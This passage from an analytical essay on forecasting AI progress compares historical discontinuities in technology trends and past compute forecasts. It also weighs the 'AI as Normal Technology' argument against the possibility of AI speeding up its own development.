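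The two AI trends in the sample were smooth. AlexNet was only a few years ahead of its trend, which was based on just two years of contest results. Chess ratings rose so evenly that a point four years ahead of the line in 2008 stood out to Grace. The first reasoning models, in 2024, brought a smaller jump than either, equal to about nine months of progress at the earlier pace.

Changes of slope match what happened in 2024 more closely, and they were fairly common. Grace found sharp changes in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15, at least one change coincided with a discontinuity. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. Still, it suggests that a jump followed by a steeper line, the shape that best predicted AI capability in Epoch AI's tests, has occurred before in other trends.

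The periods of faster growth varied widely in length. The brightest artificial light grew brighter by about half a percent a year until the 1940s, then by an average of 90% a year for 65 years, mostly because of lasers. The record temperature for superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year. A new family of materials raised it from around 30 kelvin in 1986 to about 125 kelvin by 1988, a far larger gain than in the years that followed.

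Some sudden jumps came from steady progress that passed a threshold. Aircraft became faster every year after 1903, but none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles across the Atlantic until 1919. The first to do it non-stop was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner, so the speed record for crossing the ocean jumped. AI's usefulness may jump in the same way when a system becomes reliable enough.

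The history of ships is a reason for caution about curves that rise towards infinity. The size of the Royal Navy's largest warships fitted a hyperbola that pointed to infinitely large ships in the late 1860s. In 1858 the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel launched the *Great Eastern*, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It lost money for years, and about forty years passed before anyone built a larger one. The *Great Eastern* was 400 years ahead of an exponential trend but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the hyperbola. The ship therefore counts as one of the greatest leaps in the history of technology or as a minor deviation, depending on the curve one fits.

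### Forecasts of AI compute

Some past forecasts of AI compute were too high and others were too low. In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, found that the compute used to train 15 notable systems had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown 11.5 times a year. Others produced the best-known forecast by extending this trend into the future.

| Claim | Basis | What happened |
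|---|---|---|
| Compute doubles every 3.4 months (Amodei and Hernandez, 2018) | 15 systems since 2012 | The largest runs grew about four- to fivefold a year, a doubling every five to six months |
| Growth has stalled since 2018 (Lyzhov, 2021) | The same data with seven later models | GPT-4 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3, less than three years later |
| Growth is unsustainable and may already be slowing (Lohn and Musser, 2022) | The cost of continuing the 3.4-month trend | Growth had slowed, but it continued at four- to fivefold a year |

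The first forecast failed because it treated a jump in compute as steady growth. Its 15 systems included both ordinary models and the first of the very expensive ones, and a single line through the two groups was steeper than the trend in ordinary models. Sevilla and colleagues could reproduce the result, with a doubling time of 3.7 months for 2012 to 2017, but their data give 5.7 months for 2012 to 2022. The 3.4-month trend implied that compute would grow more than 500-fold in the 31 months from AlphaGo Zero to GPT-3. By Lyzhov's count, GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

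Lyzhov then made the opposite mistake by measuring growth from AlphaGo Zero, an extreme case that used most of its compute to simulate games for its own training data. From that high point, growth seemed to have stopped, although language models were growing very fast. Both errors came from relying on a few record-setting systems, and the estimates of AI's recent acceleration also rely on only a few such systems.

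Lohn and Musser were right that the 3.4-month trend could not last. If the price of compute had stayed the same, the trend would have raised the cost of one training run from GPT-3's estimated $4.6 million to about $37 trillion by the end of 2026, more than the United States produces in a year. But they mistakenly treated it as the trend developers were following, when actual growth was much slower and therefore much more affordable.

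They and others also underestimated how much companies would spend. Sevilla and colleagues listed limited budgets among the possible causes of slower growth in large models, along with the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, the difficulty of building large clusters and companies keeping their largest models secret. Their example of a limited budget was the $500 million in cloud credits that OpenAI had received from Microsoft. In 2024 OpenAI spent about ten times that amount on research compute alone.

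A wide range of predictions held up better than any single trend line. Epoch AI later checked what someone could have predicted from data up to June 2020. Training compute had grown by about 3 to 7 times a year, depending on the choice of models. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at these rates gives roughly 8 × 10²⁴ to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the largest model of March 2023. GPT-4, at about 2 × 10²⁵, is well inside that range. But Epoch AI made this check with hindsight, and the range is too wide to have been much use for planning a data centre.

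### Expectations before the AI slumps

Forecasts of what AI would be able to do have a worse record. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. A computer first beat the reigning world champion in a match in 1997, almost thirty years late, and the 1965 prediction missed its date by at least as much.

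Early programs solved small problems, and researchers expected the same methods to work on larger ones. But many of the programs worked by searching through possibilities, and the number of possibilities grows very quickly as a problem gets larger. A typical chess position allows about 35 moves, so looking ahead by one more move for each side multiplies the work by more than 1,000. This growth was a central criticism in the mathematician James Lighthill's 1973 report for the British government, which then cut its support for AI research. Faster hardware eventually overcame the problem in chess. The median computer in Nordhaus's sample was about 340,000 times as fast in the 1990s as in the 1950s.

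The second slump came despite a commercial boom. In the 1980s, companies sold expert systems, programs that applied rules drawn from interviews with human specialists. The rules were expensive to maintain and failed in unforeseen situations, and the market for the specialised computers that ran many of these programs collapsed in 1987.

Computing kept getting cheaper through both slumps in AI funding and enthusiasm, which Douglas and Verstyuk date to 1974–1980 and 1987–2000. Cheap compute was therefore not enough to prevent a slump when the methods of the time could not make good use of it. Douglas and Verstyuk report that the slumps do not stand out in their long-run model of AI research, which could mean that research continued steadily while money and public attention came and went. But their data series have only one value per decade before 2000, so they could hardly show a six-year slump.

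Unlike Simon and Newell, today's developers have measured how results improve with resources. These scaling laws have held over many orders of magnitude of compute, but whether lower error on text will lead to machines capable of "any work a person can do" is still a matter of judgement, as it was in 1965.

### AI as a normal technology

The 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the most developed case for treating AI like earlier technologies. It distinguishes between progress in AI methods, the development of products that use those methods, and the much slower process of people and organisations learning to use the products. They argue that AI will have large effects over decades, because the last step depends on how quickly human institutions change.

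Electricity is their leading precedent. Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Early adopters often replaced one large steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried its power to every machine. The big gains came in the 1920s, after manufacturers had given each machine its own motor and rearranged their factories around the flow of work. Computers followed a similar course. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

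More recent evidence also suggests that an input can quickly become cheaper while the economy gains little from it. Coyle and Hampton found that the cost of computation was still falling rapidly when productivity growth began to slow in many countries in the mid-2000s. This counts against one possible explanation for the slowdown, that digital technology had started improving more slowly.

This is consistent with AI capabilities improving faster since 2024. Motors and power stations improved quickly during the same decades that factories were slow to use them. The argument is about the gap between what a technology can do and what it changes, so it is strongest against people who expect the economy to transform within a few years of a rise in benchmark scores.

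The main reply is that AI can take over the work of improving AI, which no dynamo could do for electricity. The delay that Narayanan and Kapoor describe is also shortest at AI companies, which build the tools, employ people keen to use them and need no outside permission to change how they work. The best evidence for this reply is METR's finding that Anthropic's models recently improved about twice as fast as before, mostly with AI's help, though the finding covers only one company and about one year.

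Computing offers a partial precedent here too, because better chips made better design tools, which helped to make better chips. Engineers have designed chips with the help of computers for decades, and nobody could lay out billions of transistors by hand. The researchers whom Bloom and colleagues counted already had those tools, yet the industry still needed about 15% more researchers for each doubling, because the problems grew harder faster than the tools improved.

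Chip design software is a weaker form of self-improvement than the one AI companies hope for. It carries out steps that engineers have specified, while language models write new code and have begun to choose experiments. AI software can also change within days, whereas a new generation of chips needs a new factory. Each round of self-improvement might therefore improve AI more than it did chips, though AI's problems might also get harder more quickly. The chip industry's tools never let it keep up its pace without more people. An AI developer would clearly depart from that precedent if it kept improving its models at the same rate for several years without adding staff or compute.
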